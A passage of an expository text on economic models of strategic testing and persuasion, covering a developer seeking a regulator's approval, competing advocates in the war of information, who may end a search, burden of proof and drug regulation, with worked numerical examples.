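Later events can alter the payoff too. USC's *Too Much Information?* (2008), a press release about the model, uses the drug company Merck as an example. Five years after Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx, a study it had funded to test the drug against colon polyps showed that Vioxx significantly raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck later faced a settlement of $4.85 billion. The case shows that missing evidence can hurt the company as well as its customers, though it doesn't establish why Merck ran the trials it did.

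The prospect of such losses changes the developer's rule only if they are large enough. Suppose approval is worth 100 to the developer, and it will later pay a fine if the system turns out to be unsafe. If the fine is 60, each unsafe approval still leaves the developer 40 ahead, so it stops testing at 2/3, as before. If the fine is 150, each one leaves it 50 behind, so it tests until it is nearly certain. The rule changes when the expected fine equals the value of approval, and a smaller fine leads to no extra tests.

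### Settling for second best

Many regulators have a middle option, such as a limited release to a few users, and Brocas and Carrillo's model includes one. Suppose the regulator's payoff is 1 from a limited release whether or not the system is safe, 1.5 from approving a safe system or refusing an unsafe one, and 0 from a mistake. The regulator approves fully if it believes the probability that the system is safe is at least 2/3, refuses if it is below 1/3, and allows a limited release in between. At 0.5, the limited release is the default.

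The developer prefers a full release to a limited one and a limited one to none. While the belief is between 1/3 and 2/3, the developer can safely keep testing, because the regulator will allow at least a limited release until the belief drops below 1/3. If the belief falls to 1/3, the developer can either stop and keep the limited release or continue and risk refusal. The chance of climbing from 1/3 to 2/3 before sinking to zero is one half, so the developer stops if a limited release is worth more than half as much to it as a full one.

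A developer who is willing to settle for a limited release gets a full release half the time and a limited one otherwise. The regulator never refuses this developer's systems, and a third of the unsafe ones get a full release. A developer who isn't willing to settle gets a full release 75% of the time and a refusal 25% of the time.

The regulator does better with the second developer, even though it gives full approval to more unsafe systems. Its average payoff is 1.125, because the extra tests also identify half of the unsafe systems with near certainty. With the developer who settles, its average payoff is 1, the same as with no tests. With full information, it would be 1.5.

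A regulator that cares more about getting the decision right can be easier or harder to influence, depending on its starting belief. When full approval of a safe system and refusal of an unsafe one are worth more, the middle option becomes less attractive and the two thresholds move closer together, say from 1/3 and 2/3 to 0.4 and 0.6. For a developer willing to settle for the middle option under either pair of thresholds, this raises the chance of a full release from 65% to 75% if the starting belief is 0.55, but lowers it from 35% to 25% if the starting belief is 0.45. Brocas and Carrillo conclude that a chair prefers committee members with strong concerns only when their initial beliefs already lean the chair's way.

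Some advocates can't run tests themselves and have to buy them. In *The Design and Price of Influence*, Boleslavsky and Kolb (2025) study a decision-maker with a safe middle option and two risky ones, and a monopolist who designs and sells tests to an advocate. The monopolist doesn't know how strongly the advocate prefers one risky option to the other. To maximize profit, it offers some types of advocate tests that differ from the ones they would have designed themselves. The decision-maker can learn more from these tests, and so may be better off when the advocate has to buy tests from a profit-seeking seller rather than designing them.

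### A regulator that can check for itself

So far the regulator has had only the developer's evidence. Brocas and Carrillo also let the decision-maker pay to learn the truth for certain after the advocate stops. Suppose this costs the regulator 0.3. With the payoffs above, a regulator that pays always makes the right decision and receives 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2. If it instead approves at a belief b without checking, it expects 1.5b, which is less than 1.2 whenever b is below 0.8. So if the developer stopped at 2/3, the regulator would pay for certainty and refuse every unsafe system.

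The developer therefore keeps testing until the belief reaches 0.8, where the regulator is willing to approve without checking. By the formula, wrongful approvals fall from half of unsafe systems to a quarter. The limited release drops out as well, because at any belief between 0.2 and 0.8 the regulator would rather pay for certainty. Other prices work the same way:

| Price of certainty | Belief at which the developer stops | Approval rate, unsafe systems | Regulator's average payoff |
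|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.667 | 50% | 1.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 25% | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.933 | 7% | 1.45 |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1.5 |

The first row assumes a developer who won't accept a limited release. At a price of 0.5 or more, checking is never worthwhile and the option has no effect.

The regulator never pays for certainty in this model. At a price of 0.3, its average payoff is 1.31, compared with 1.2 if it checked every system itself, because the developer does the extra testing for free. Brocas and Carrillo suggest that if the developer were unsure of the regulator's costs, it would sometimes stop too early, and the regulator would then check.

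### Choosing the test in advance

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory of Bayesian persuasion, the advocate designs a single test in advance and must report its result truthfully, rather than deciding when to stop an ordinary series of tests.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor and the judge both put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge convicts at 0.5 or above. With a perfect investigation, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The probability of guilt among those 60 is 0.5, so the judge convicts them all.

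The arithmetic is the same as the developer's. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the formula for wrongful approvals gives 3/7. The judge decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if the judge acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor needs a test with just the right error rate and has to commit to it. Brocas and Carrillo's advocate can produce the same final beliefs without either, by stopping an ordinary series of tests at the right moment. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their advocate wouldn't want more evidence after the best test, whatever its result, so it loses nothing by promising not to look further. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, proved that as the costs of testing and delay shrink to zero, an advocate who decides step by step does as well as one who commits to the best possible test.

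Truthful reporting still matters in both models. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that law or custom often secures it. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) relaxes this requirement. Its advocate tests in private and chooses which results to disclose, but can't falsify them. Under general conditions, this advocate can still do as well as one with full commitment.

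An advocate that chooses when to stop testing might also blur the results, for example by publishing rough summaries. *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies an advocate that can do both when delay is costly. It proves that full transparency is best for the advocate as long as the published reports never move public belief faster than the raw evidence could have. Blurring slows the public's learning or makes its timing less predictable, either of which adds to the expected cost of delay. Under that condition, requiring the advocate to publish everything wouldn't reduce its influence, because it would have done so anyway.

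Without the condition, the advocate can do better by blurring the evidence. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's counterexample, the advocate reveals nothing until a set date, then quickly reveals only whether the evidence so far favors it. Half the time the summary is favorable, which raises the belief from 0.5 to about 2/3, just enough to persuade. A favorable summary can reflect either strong evidence or evidence that would have been too weak to persuade by itself. With full publication, the belief would reach the threshold by that date less than half the time, so an advocate facing a deadline prefers the summary.

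### Costly tests and large steps

A developer who has to pay for tests won't continue forever after bad results. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the advocate still stops at the decision threshold, but it also gives up at some lower belief, where the chance of approval no longer justifies the cost. The 60/40 tests show how large the effect can be. The belief starts at 0.5, and two more passes than fails bring approval at 0.692:

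| Cost per test, as a share of the value of approval | Belief at which the developer gives up | Approval rate, safe systems | Approval rate, unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Never | 100% | 44% |
| 4% | 0.23 | 81% | 36% |
| 6% | 0.31 | 69% | 31% |
| 9% | 0.40 | 47% | 21% |

Above about 17%, the developer runs no tests and the regulator refuses every system. Higher costs reduce wrongful approvals but also lead the developer to abandon safe systems, and the share of approved systems that are safe stays at 69% throughout. Henry and Ottaviani find the same pattern. When tests are free and delay has no cost, an advocate who controls the testing causes no wrongful rejections but too many wrongful approvals. When tests are costly, the advocate also gives up on good projects too early.

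Costs also make the accuracy of the tests matter. When tests are free and move beliefs in small steps, accuracy doesn't affect the chance of approval. In Urgun and Whitmeyer's model, where delay is costly, clearer evidence raises the chance of persuasion because it makes waiting for more evidence worthwhile for the advocate. A higher cost of delay lowers that chance. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) showed that the graphical method still works with costly tests if the cost is proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty.

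Tests that move the belief in large steps work against the developer, because they carry it past the threshold instead of just up to it. The false-approval formula then applies with the belief reached in place of a. The free 60/40 tests reach 0.692, so they let through 44% of unsafe systems instead of 50%. With tests that a safe system passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, a single pass raises the belief from 0.5 to 0.9. The developer still stops testing as soon as the belief reaches the threshold. But only a ninth of unsafe systems ever reach it, and a perfect test would let none through.

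In the red-team tests described earlier, the belief rises in much smaller steps. Each clean answer raises the odds of safety by only about half a percent, so the developer can stop testing with the belief almost exactly at 2/3. If it can keep adding prompts for free, 49.9% of unsafe systems eventually win approval.

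## Two opposed parties: the side that is behind keeps searching

Suppose the developer has an opponent, perhaps a rival company or a campaign group, that wants the regulator to refuse the release and can run the same free tests. When the public belief reaches 2/3, the developer stops, as before. The opponent would lose if the regulator decided then, so it has nothing to lose from another test and keeps testing. If its tests bring the belief back below 2/3, the opponent stops and the developer starts again. One side is always behind, so testing continues until the regulator is almost certain. Although neither side cares whether the system is safe, the regulator now loses almost nothing, compared with 1,250 on every 100 systems when the developer controlled the tests.

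This works because the tests are free. If they cost money, the side that is behind eventually gives up, and the decision-maker has to act on the evidence gathered by then. *The War of Information* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2012) works out when each side gives up and how much the decision-maker has learned by that point.

### The contest

Gul and Pesendorfer's main example is a political campaign. A party proposes a new policy, and interest groups campaign for and against it until polls show that voters decisively favor or oppose the policy. In their 2006 draft, they mention the American debates over health care under President Clinton and Social Security under President Bush.

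Suppose the supporters of a health care plan gain 1 if it wins, and its opponents gain 1 if it loses. The median voter decides the outcome and wants only to pick the better policy, so the decision threshold is a public belief of 1/2 that the plan is better. The belief also starts at 1/2. Evidence arrives continuously as a noisy signal that tends to drift upward if the plan is better and downward if it is worse. Everyone sees the same evidence, and both sides learn what the voter believes from frequent polls. The draft notes that real campaigners distort the facts, but it assumes that voters allow for this and models only the unbiased information that remains.

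The trailing side, which would lose if the voter decided now, pays for more evidence, while the leading side pays nothing. If the belief crosses 1/2, they swap roles, and when the trailing side gives up, the voter decides. In an ordinary war of attrition, both sides pay until one drops out, and their spending produces no information. Here a side can stop paying while it is ahead and resume if it falls behind, and the money buys evidence that the voter can use.

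Each side has to choose the belief at which it will give up. The draft describes these choices with two numbers between 0 and 1, a1 for the supporters' persistence and a2 for the opponents'. The supporters give up when the belief falls to (1 − a1)/2, and the opponents give up when it rises to (1 + a2)/2. A side with persistence 0 gives up as soon as it falls behind, and a side with persistence 1 never does. The results are then

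supporters' chance of winning = a1 / (a1 + a2)

accuracy = 1/2 + a1a2 / (a1 + a2)

supporters' payoff = a1 / (a1 + a2) × [1 − k1 × a2 × ln((1 + a1)/(1 − a1))]

Accuracy is the probability that the voter picks the better policy, k1 measures the supporters' cost of providing evidence relative to the value of winning, and ln is the natural logarithm. Swapping the subscripts gives the opponents' payoff.

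Each side's chance of winning comes from the earlier formula for reaching one belief before another, starting from a belief of 1/2. If the supporters win, the final belief is (1 + a2)/2, which is also the probability that the voter is right to adopt the plan. If the opponents win, the voter is right to reject it with probability (1 + a1)/2. The accuracy formula is the average of these two probabilities, weighted by each side's chance of winning.

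The term subtracted in the payoff formula is the supporters' expected cost. They incur this cost only while they are behind, and it is higher if the opponents are persistent, because the belief then has more chances to fall back below 1/2. The draft states the cost per unit of time as k1/4, but the formula fits a cost of k1/2. The discrepancy affects only the units of k1, not the chance of winning or the accuracy.

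### An equal and an unequal contest

The draft proves that each pair of costs leads to exactly one pair of persistence levels. One can also work backwards. At the best stopping belief, the gain from persisting slightly longer equals the extra cost, which gives

1/k1 = a2 × ln((1 + a1)/(1 − a1)) + 2a1(a1 + a2)/(1 − a1²)

If both parties have persistence 0.6, the right-hand side is 0.83 + 2.25, or 3.08, so each party's cost is about 0.32. If the supporters have persistence 0.9 and the opponents 0.2, their costs are about 0.09 and 1.21.

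| | Equal contest | Unequal contest |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence of supporters, opponents | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.9, 0.2 |
| Cost of supporters, opponents | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.09, 1.21 |
| Belief at which the supporters give up | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Belief at which the opponents give up | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Supporters' chance of winning | 50% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 66% |

In the unequal contest, the supporters win 98% of the time if the plan is better and 65% of the time if it is worse. They also provide most of the evidence, paying for it during about 88% of the campaign. Yet they expect to spend only 4% of the value of winning, while the opponents expect to spend 8%.

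The evidence is genuine in both contests, and the voter interprets it correctly. The voter does worse in the second because the opponents lack the means to challenge a small lead.

### Why one side's effort discourages the other

To win, a side that is behind has to bring the belief back past 1/2 and keep it there until the other side gives up. A small lead is enough against a rival that gives up easily. Against a persistent rival, the belief may cross 1/2 many times, and the side that was behind must start searching again each time it loses the lead. A comeback against a persistent rival is therefore less likely to succeed and takes more searching.

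By the draft's formulas, supporters with a cost of 0.32 keep searching until the belief falls to 0.14 if their opponents' persistence is 0.2, to 0.20 if it is 0.6, and to 0.24 if it is 0.9. A low cost therefore helps a side both by making it more persistent and by making its rival less persistent.

The abstract of the published article states the effect of a higher cost backwards, apparently by mistake. Gul and Pesendorfer's 2010 version matches the draft, and so does Zhou's solution of the published model, which uses a different method. In *Information gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012) find the same pattern in a similar model, which they also tested in the laboratory.

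If the supporters vowed never to give up and the opponents believed them, the opponents would give up sooner. But the opponents know that once the belief had fallen far enough, the supporters would do better to quit than to keep their word. The draft proves that when neither side believes empty threats of this kind, the only equilibrium is the one in which each side gives up at its own fixed belief.

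Discouragement also limits how much information competition brings out. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study advocates who choose whole tests in advance. Zhou compares this with advocates who decide step by step whether to continue testing. In both cases, more advocates or more strongly opposed interests tend to bring out more information. But for any outcome of the step-by-step contest, the one-shot contest has an outcome that is at least as informative. An advocate deciding step by step has less reason to continue, because a rival may keep the tests going past the point where the advocate would want to stop.

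### Why the voter wants an even contest

The opponents in the unequal contest give up when the belief reaches 0.6, so when the supporters win, the voter is right to adopt the plan only 60% of the time. More persistence from the supporters can't change that, and only makes the opponents' victories rarer and more reliable. Even if the supporters never gave up, overall accuracy would be just 66.7%, barely higher than it is already.

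If the opponents gave up as soon as they fell behind, accuracy would be 50%, the same as with no campaign. The supporters would then be in the same position as the developer who controls all the tests.

An unequal contest helps even less when the voter already leans towards the stronger side. Suppose the voter's belief starts at 0.7. The beliefs at which the two sides give up don't depend on the starting belief, so the equal contest still ends at 0.2 or 0.8 and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. In the unequal contest, 0.7 is already above the point at which the opponents give up, so they provide no evidence and accuracy stays at 70%.

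Raising the stronger side's cost can therefore help the voter, even though it makes honest evidence more expensive. Suppose the opponents' cost stays at 1.21 while a tax raises the supporters' cost:

| Supporters' cost | Supporters give up at | Opponents give up at | Supporters win | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 82% | 66.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 79% | 67.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 69% | 68.4% |
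| 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 63% | 68.6% |
| 1.21 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 50% | 67.6% |

As the supporters become less persistent, the opponents hold out longer, so a victory for the supporters becomes better evidence for the plan. Up to a cost of about 0.7, this gain outweighs the evidence lost from the supporters, but beyond that, further taxes hurt the voter.

The draft proves that raising the weaker side's cost always reduces accuracy. Raising the stronger side's cost improves accuracy only if the weaker side's persistence is below a certain cutoff. This cutoff is about 0.45 when the stronger side's persistence is 0.9, and it never exceeds about 0.48. In the equal contest, raising either side's cost makes the voter worse off. But if one side is weak enough, even taxing both sides equally improves accuracy.

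Gul and Pesendorfer apply this to campaign finance. A limit on individual donations makes fundraising harder for the side with wealthier supporters, which may be a reason for such limits even if campaigns provide only honest and useful information. The gains in the table are small, though, and lowering the weaker side's cost raises accuracy far more. With the supporters' cost still at 0.09, halving the opponents' cost raises accuracy from 66% to 75%, and cutting it to 0.09 raises accuracy to 92%.

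Clearer evidence has the same effect as lower costs for both sides. As the evidence becomes very precise, the voter almost always chooses correctly and the two sides spend almost nothing. As it becomes very noisy, accuracy falls towards 50%, but both sides keep spending. With equal costs, each side's expected payoff approaches a third of the value of winning, so their combined spending approaches the remaining third.

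### When one side already knows the truth

So far neither side has known more than the voter. The 2006 draft also considers a lawsuit in which the defendant knows whether they are liable, while the plaintiff and the jury don't. The defendant's willingness to continue is then also evidence about whether they are liable.

In the equilibrium that the draft examines, a defendant who isn't liable never gives up. A liable defendant continues until the jury's belief that they aren't liable falls to a certain level. After that, they give up at random, at a rate that exactly offsets any further evidence against them. Suppose that level is 0.3 and the next piece of evidence would lower the belief to 0.25. If liable defendants give up with probability 22%, continuing makes it more likely that a defendant isn't liable, and the belief returns to 0.3.

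The draft calls this level a signaling barrier. The belief can't fall below it while the defendant keeps fighting, however strong the evidence becomes. If the defendant gives up, the jury knows that the defendant is liable, and the belief drops to zero.

The plaintiff therefore behaves as if facing an opponent who never quits. With a cost of 0.32, the plaintiff gives up when the belief reaches about 0.75. A defendant who isn't liable always wins, and one who is liable wins about a third of the time, so the jury is right 83% of the time. If both sides had the same cost of 0.32 and neither knew the truth, the jury would be right 80% of the time, whether or not the defendant was liable. The defendant's knowledge makes the jury slightly more accurate, and all its remaining mistakes favor liable defendants.

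The defendant's cost no longer affects accuracy. If his cost rises, the barrier moves closer to 1/2 and the trial ends sooner, but only liable defendants give up, so the jury learns just as much. A lower cost for the plaintiff still makes the jury more accurate.

This equilibrium depends on how jurors interpret a refusal to settle. If they took it as a sign of liability, even defendants who were not liable might sometimes give up. The draft notes that such equilibria exist but excludes them because they rely on beliefs that standard tests of reasonable inference rule out.

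### Does the leading side really rest?

The draft assumes that only the trailing side provides evidence, and later defends this on the grounds that no advocate can expect more evidence to move the belief in their favor on average. While the other side is still testing, extra evidence from the leader costs money and doesn't change the leader's chance of winning. Once the other side has given up, the leader has already won, and more evidence could only put the win at risk. Zhou agrees that the leading party has no reason to continue, even if the rules allow it.

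The draft extends this result to contests in which both sides can search at once but the second side's search adds no evidence. The side that is ahead still doesn't search, and the equilibrium is still unique. If two sides searching together produce evidence faster than one, other equilibria may exist, according to the draft.

A deadline gives the leading side another reason to stop testing. Suppose the vote will take place after two more 60/40 tests, and the supporters are one favorable result ahead, at a belief of 0.6. They lose only if both tests go against them, so they have a 76% chance of winning. Adding two more tests of their own before the vote would lower that chance to 70%, so they would prefer to wait for the vote even if tests were free. The trailing side would want as many tests as possible before the deadline, but might give up early if there was no longer time to catch up.

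Tests that move the belief in large steps also give the side that is ahead a reason to rest. In the equal contest, supporters at a belief of 0.7 have an 83% chance of winning if the contest runs its normal course. A perfect test would lower that to 70%, because its good results would move the belief much further than they need. Their opponents would want the same test, since it would raise their chance from 17% to 30%.

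The leader can safely stop testing only if it can resume later. Zhou briefly considers rules under which a player who stops can't return, which leaves the other player in full control of the testing. Suppose tests are free and the supporters leave for good at a belief of 0.6. The opponents would keep testing until the belief fell just below 1/2. That would happen 80% of the time, so the supporters would win only 20% of the time. If the supporters could return, both sides would test until the truth was clear, and the supporters would win 60% of the time.

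A leader might also test to build a lead large enough to deter its opponent from testing. This doesn't help in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, where it costs nothing to start testing. Suppose instead that the opponents must first pay to set up a laboratory, and will do so only if the belief is below 0.65. Once they have one, the contest runs as before and ends when the belief reaches 0.2 or 0.8. If the supporters don't test at a belief of 0.6, the opponents set up their laboratory and the supporters have a 67% chance of winning. If the supporters first run one 60/40 test, there is a 52% chance of a good result, which raises the belief to 0.69, so the opponents don't set up a laboratory and the supporters win. After a bad result, the supporters still win half the time. Their overall chance is then 76%, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about 9% of the value of winning.

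The side that is ahead can also keep testing when it knows the truth. The draft notes that in some equilibria it pays for more evidence because the jury would treat stopping as an admission. The draft excludes these equilibria by assumption, but acknowledges that the assumption is harder to justify here than when both sides know equally little.

The claim that the leader stops testing is therefore most secure when both sides know only what the public knows, can return to testing at any time, and pay nothing extra to restart. The leader could plausibly do most of the testing instead where studies are expensive to set up or silence looks suspicious.

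### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Gul and Pesendorfer take the two sides' interests as given. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask whether a decision-maker who has to hire people to look for evidence should give them opposed interests.

Suppose a government can move a policy in either of two directions or leave it alone. There may be evidence for each direction, and if both pieces are found, they cancel and the policy stays as it is. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The government can't observe how hard anyone searches, and can base pay only on its final decision.

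If a neutral investigator runs one search, the government changes its policy 30% of the time. Running both searches raises this to 42%, because the government changes the policy only if exactly one search succeeds. The second search adds only 12 percentage points, so the government must pay the investigator at least 8.33 per policy change to make that search worthwhile. At that rate, the government pays an average of 3.5 for work that costs the investigator 2.

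It is cheaper to hire two advocates and pay each only if the policy moves in their direction. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 21% of the time. A payment of 4.76 for a win covers each advocate's search cost on average, so the government pays an average of 2 in total, which equals the cost of the two searches.

If each search succeeds half the time, a second search makes the neutral investigator no more likely to change the policy, so no payment of this kind will induce one. With a higher success rate, a second search makes a change less likely. If the investigator searches in one direction first and finds something, searching in the other can only cancel that finding. Even a neutral investigator then has the same reason to stop as the developer at 2/3, because the pay depends on reaching a decisive result.

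The advocates have an advantage in this example because pay is tied to the decision. If the government could instead pay 3.33 for each piece of evidence, a neutral investigator would willingly run both searches for an average of 2, the same as the advocates. But *Partisan Advocates*, which extends Dewatripont and Tirole's analysis to contracts that depend on the information provided, finds that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when they argue for opposing sides.

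The advocates in the example also have equal costs and equal chances of success. When these differ, the decision-maker may learn little, as the unequal contest shows. An advocate has no reason to hand over evidence that helps the other side, so the arrangement works best when each side can find the evidence it needs on its own.

Competition is also less certain to help if the parties can distort their evidence. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) compares one sender with two opposed senders when senders can misreport at some loss to themselves. In that setting, a single sender causes mistakes in only one direction, but two opposed senders can cause them in both. The decision-maker does better with two only if the total expected loss from both kinds of mistake is smaller than the loss a single sender would cause.

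## Who may end the search, and what happens by default

In the two-party contests above, testing continued until neither side wanted more. Other arrangements let one party end the testing alone. Zhou compares the two rules and finds that the group learns too little if either party can end the search. If both must agree, the group never learns too little, but it may spend more on tests than the results are worth to it.

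### One party's word or both

Suppose the developer gains 100 from approval, and an outside evaluator shares the regulator's concerns. The evaluator loses 50 if the regulator approves an unsafe system and 25 if it refuses a safe one. The belief that the system is safe starts at 0.5, and the regulator approves at 2/3. Each 60/40 test reduces both parties' payoffs by 0.2. As in Zhou's model, these reductions continue for both until testing ends, even if one of them would rather stop.

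| Who can end the testing | Beliefs at which it ends | Approval rate, safe / unsafe systems | Average number of tests | Developer's gain | Evaluator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | 0.02 or 0.69 | 99% / 44% | 17 | 68 | 14.4 |
| Evaluator alone | 0.16 or 0.94 | 81% / 5% | 21 | 39 | 7.7 |
| Either one | 0.40 or 0.69 | 47% / 21% | 2 | 34 | 12.2 |
| Only both together | 0.03 or 0.94 | 98% / 6% | 37 | 44 | 9.1 |

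When either party can end the testing, the developer does so at 0.69. Further tests can therefore lead at best to an approval at 0.69, which is hardly better for the evaluator than a refusal, so the evaluator has little reason to continue after a bad result. It ends the testing at 0.40, although it would have continued down to 0.16 if it had sole control. Zhou calls this the control-sharing effect. A search is worth less to a party if someone else can cut it short, so that party also stops sooner.

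The developer and the evaluator run only two tests on average, and both do worse as a result. If the developer gave up its right to end the testing, its gain would rise from 34 to 39 and the evaluator's loss would fall from 12.2 to 7.7.

When both sides must agree to stop, each prolongs testing after the other wants to end it. The evaluator insists on continuing from 0.69 to 0.94, and the developer from 0.16 down to 0.03. Both would be better off with a binding deal to stop at 0.08 or 0.88. The average number of tests would fall to 22, the developer's gain would rise to 48, and the evaluator's loss would fall to 8.4. But without enforcement, the evaluator would ask for more tests at 0.88, and the developer would do the same at 0.08.

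Sharing control discourages testing under this rule too. A party that expects the other to prolong the search expects to pay for tests it doesn't want, so it is more willing to stop. The effect is small in the example, where the developer gives up at 0.025, compared with 0.017 when it is in charge. Zhou proves that two parties who must agree will not search strictly more than both would want individually, unless they fail to coordinate.

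Disagreement makes both problems worse. Two evaluators with identical concerns would run 21 tests on average under either rule, while the evaluator and the developer run two if either can stop and 37 if both must agree to stop. Zhou models disagreement by giving two parties a shared interest plus an opposed one of adjustable size. As the opposed interest grows, the most they can learn shrinks if either can stop. If both must agree to stop, the least they can learn never becomes strictly smaller.

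The outcome can also depend on what each party expects the other to do. Under the first rule, no testing is an equilibrium if each believes the other will end it immediately, and under the second, endless testing is an equilibrium if each believes the other will never stop. The table shows the equilibrium with the most testing under the first rule and the one with the least under the second.

Committees fall between these extremes. Suppose five members, ranked from most cautious to keenest on approval, are choosing between approval and refusal, and all pay the same for tests. If ending the search takes four votes, it continues until the second most cautious member is ready to approve or the second keenest is ready to refuse. If it takes two, the search ends once the second keenest member is ready to approve or the second most cautious is ready to refuse. If it takes three, the search ends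 once the middle member is ready to do either. Zhou shows that only these pivotal members matter, and that requiring more votes typically leads to more testing. Giving a chair a veto over stopping never reduces the amount of testing.

### Rivals who choose their tests at the same time

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion*, advocates choose whole tests at once, and more competition tends to reveal more information. This result depends on each advocate being able to add information, whatever the others reveal, and bring about any outcome that is more informative. Under this condition, advocates who collude don't reveal more than those who compete.

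Competition over time generally reveals less, as Zhou found, because rivals can respond. The middle option from earlier shows how.

Suppose the regulator refuses a system at beliefs below 1/3, approves it fully from 2/3 upward, and allows a limited release in between. One company profits only from limited releases, perhaps because it sells the monitoring they require. Its rival profits only if there is no limited release. Tests are free and the belief starts at 0.5.

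If they test over time, the rival continues until the belief leaves the middle range, either by reaching 2/3 or by falling just below 1/3. The monitoring company would like to move the belief back into that range, but has no reason to try because the rival would then start testing again. Testing therefore ends, and the regulator is wrong about a third of the time.

Now suppose both sides must choose their tests at the same time. If the rival's test would leave the belief at 2/3, the monitoring company can add a test that moves it to 0.6 five times out of six and to 1 otherwise. The rival can't respond, so most of what would have been full approvals become limited releases. The rival would then prefer a more informative test of its own. Complete certainty is the only outcome to which neither side wants to add a test.

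Testing over time can also lead to certainty, but the parties may instead stop halfway. Zhou points out that the difference disappears if a party that stops can never resume. The monitoring company could then wait until its rival leaves and then bring the belief back to 0.6.

### Who has to prove the case

The rule for who wins by default can affect the search as much as the rule for who may stop it. In a trial, the burden of proof determines who wins if no further evidence arrives, and therefore who has to look for more. Gul and Pesendorfer ask in their 2006 draft which burden makes verdicts most accurate when evidence costs one side more than the other. They assume that the side that would lose on the current evidence pays for more, that both sides are equally likely to be right, and that both kinds of wrong verdict are equally bad.

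They prove that the burden should fall on the side with the lower cost. Take the unequal contest from earlier, with a plaintiff whose cost is 0.09 and a defendant whose cost is 1.21. The belief that the plaintiff is right starts at 0.5, and the court chooses how high it must be for the plaintiff to win:

| Belief required for the plaintiff to win | Plaintiff gives up at | Defendant gives up at | Plaintiff wins | Correct verdicts |
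|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 82% | 66% |
| 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 63% | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.96 | 45% | 92% |

With a required belief of 0.50, the defendant has to search whenever the plaintiff is slightly ahead, and soon gives up because evidence is expensive. A plaintiff who must reach 0.90 is behind from the start and does nearly all the searching. The plaintiff gives up somewhat sooner than under the 0.50 requirement, but still only when the belief falls to 0.10, so a verdict for the defendant remains reliable. A verdict for the plaintiff becomes far more reliable.

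Accuracy peaks at a required belief between 0.96 and 0.97. At that threshold the defendant wins more often than the plaintiff, although each is equally likely to be right. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, in general, the best burden of proof more than offsets the disadvantage of the side with the higher cost.

The court has to commit to such a standard. If the search ended at a belief of 0.8, the plaintiff would probably be right, but the court would still have to rule for the defendant. This never happens in the example, because the plaintiff keeps searching until the belief is at least 0.90 or has fallen to 0.10. But if the plaintiff expected the court to relent at 0.8, the plaintiff would stop searching there.

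By this reasoning, a developer who can test its own system more cheaply than any critic should have to show that the system is safe. But the proof covers only differences in testing costs, and a regulator that considers one kind of error worse than the other would need a different calculation.

### A firm that tests and a regulator that approves

The court could commit itself because the law sets its standard, but regulators have not always been able to do the same. Henry and Ottaviani trace how American drug regulation changed. In the early twentieth century, firms could decide when to market a drug and leave doctors and patients to judge the evidence. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, Congress passed a 1938 law that required firms to submit safety data before selling a drug. The Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for more. The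 thalidomide disaster led to amendments in 1962 that strengthened the control of the agency, which can now set standards before research starts.

In their model, these stages differ in who can commit. In all three versions, the firm pays for the research and can abandon it at any time, and everyone sees the results.

- In the first version, the firm can apply only once, and the regulator must answer yes or no. This restriction helps the firm, because the regulator can't hold out for more research.
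- In the second, neither side can commit, so the regulator can keep asking for more evidence and the firm can keep supplying it.
- In the third, the regulator announces in advance the belief at which it will approve, and keeps to it.

To compare the outcomes, suppose each 60/40 test costs the firm 2% of the value of approval, and the delay reduces the value of any later decision by 2% for both sides. Compared with refusing, the regulator gains 25 by approving a safe system and loses 50 by approving an unsafe one. The belief again starts at 0.5.

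| Who can commit | Firm gives up at | Regulator approves at | Approval rate, safe / unsafe systems | Regulator's gain | Firm's gain, as a share of the value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.16 | 0.69 | 88% / 39% | 1.1 | 44% |
| Neither | 0.31 | 0.92 | 58% / 5% | 4.3 | 5% |
| Regulator | 0.23 | 0.84 | 75% / 15% | 4.5 | 18% |

If neither the regulator nor the firm can commit, the regulator asks for a lot of evidence because the firm pays for it. Only the delay discourages the regulator from asking for more. The firm foresees a long and expensive search, so it gives up after a few bad results, and many safe systems never reach the market.

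A regulator that can commit to a standard does better by promising a more lenient one. The 0.92 standard was already its best response to the firm's behavior, so lowering it slightly does the regulator very little harm. The change gives the firm a better chance of approval and keeps it testing for longer after bad results. This extra testing helps the regulator more than the lower standard hurts it. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides always gain compared with no commitment.

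The promise has to be binding because, once the belief reaches 0.84, the regulator would prefer to ask for a few more tests, and a firm that expected this would give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani also describe a more flexible promise, from work by McClellan. The regulator starts with a fixed standard and lowers it step by step if bad results would otherwise make the firm quit, but never so low that approval would do harm.

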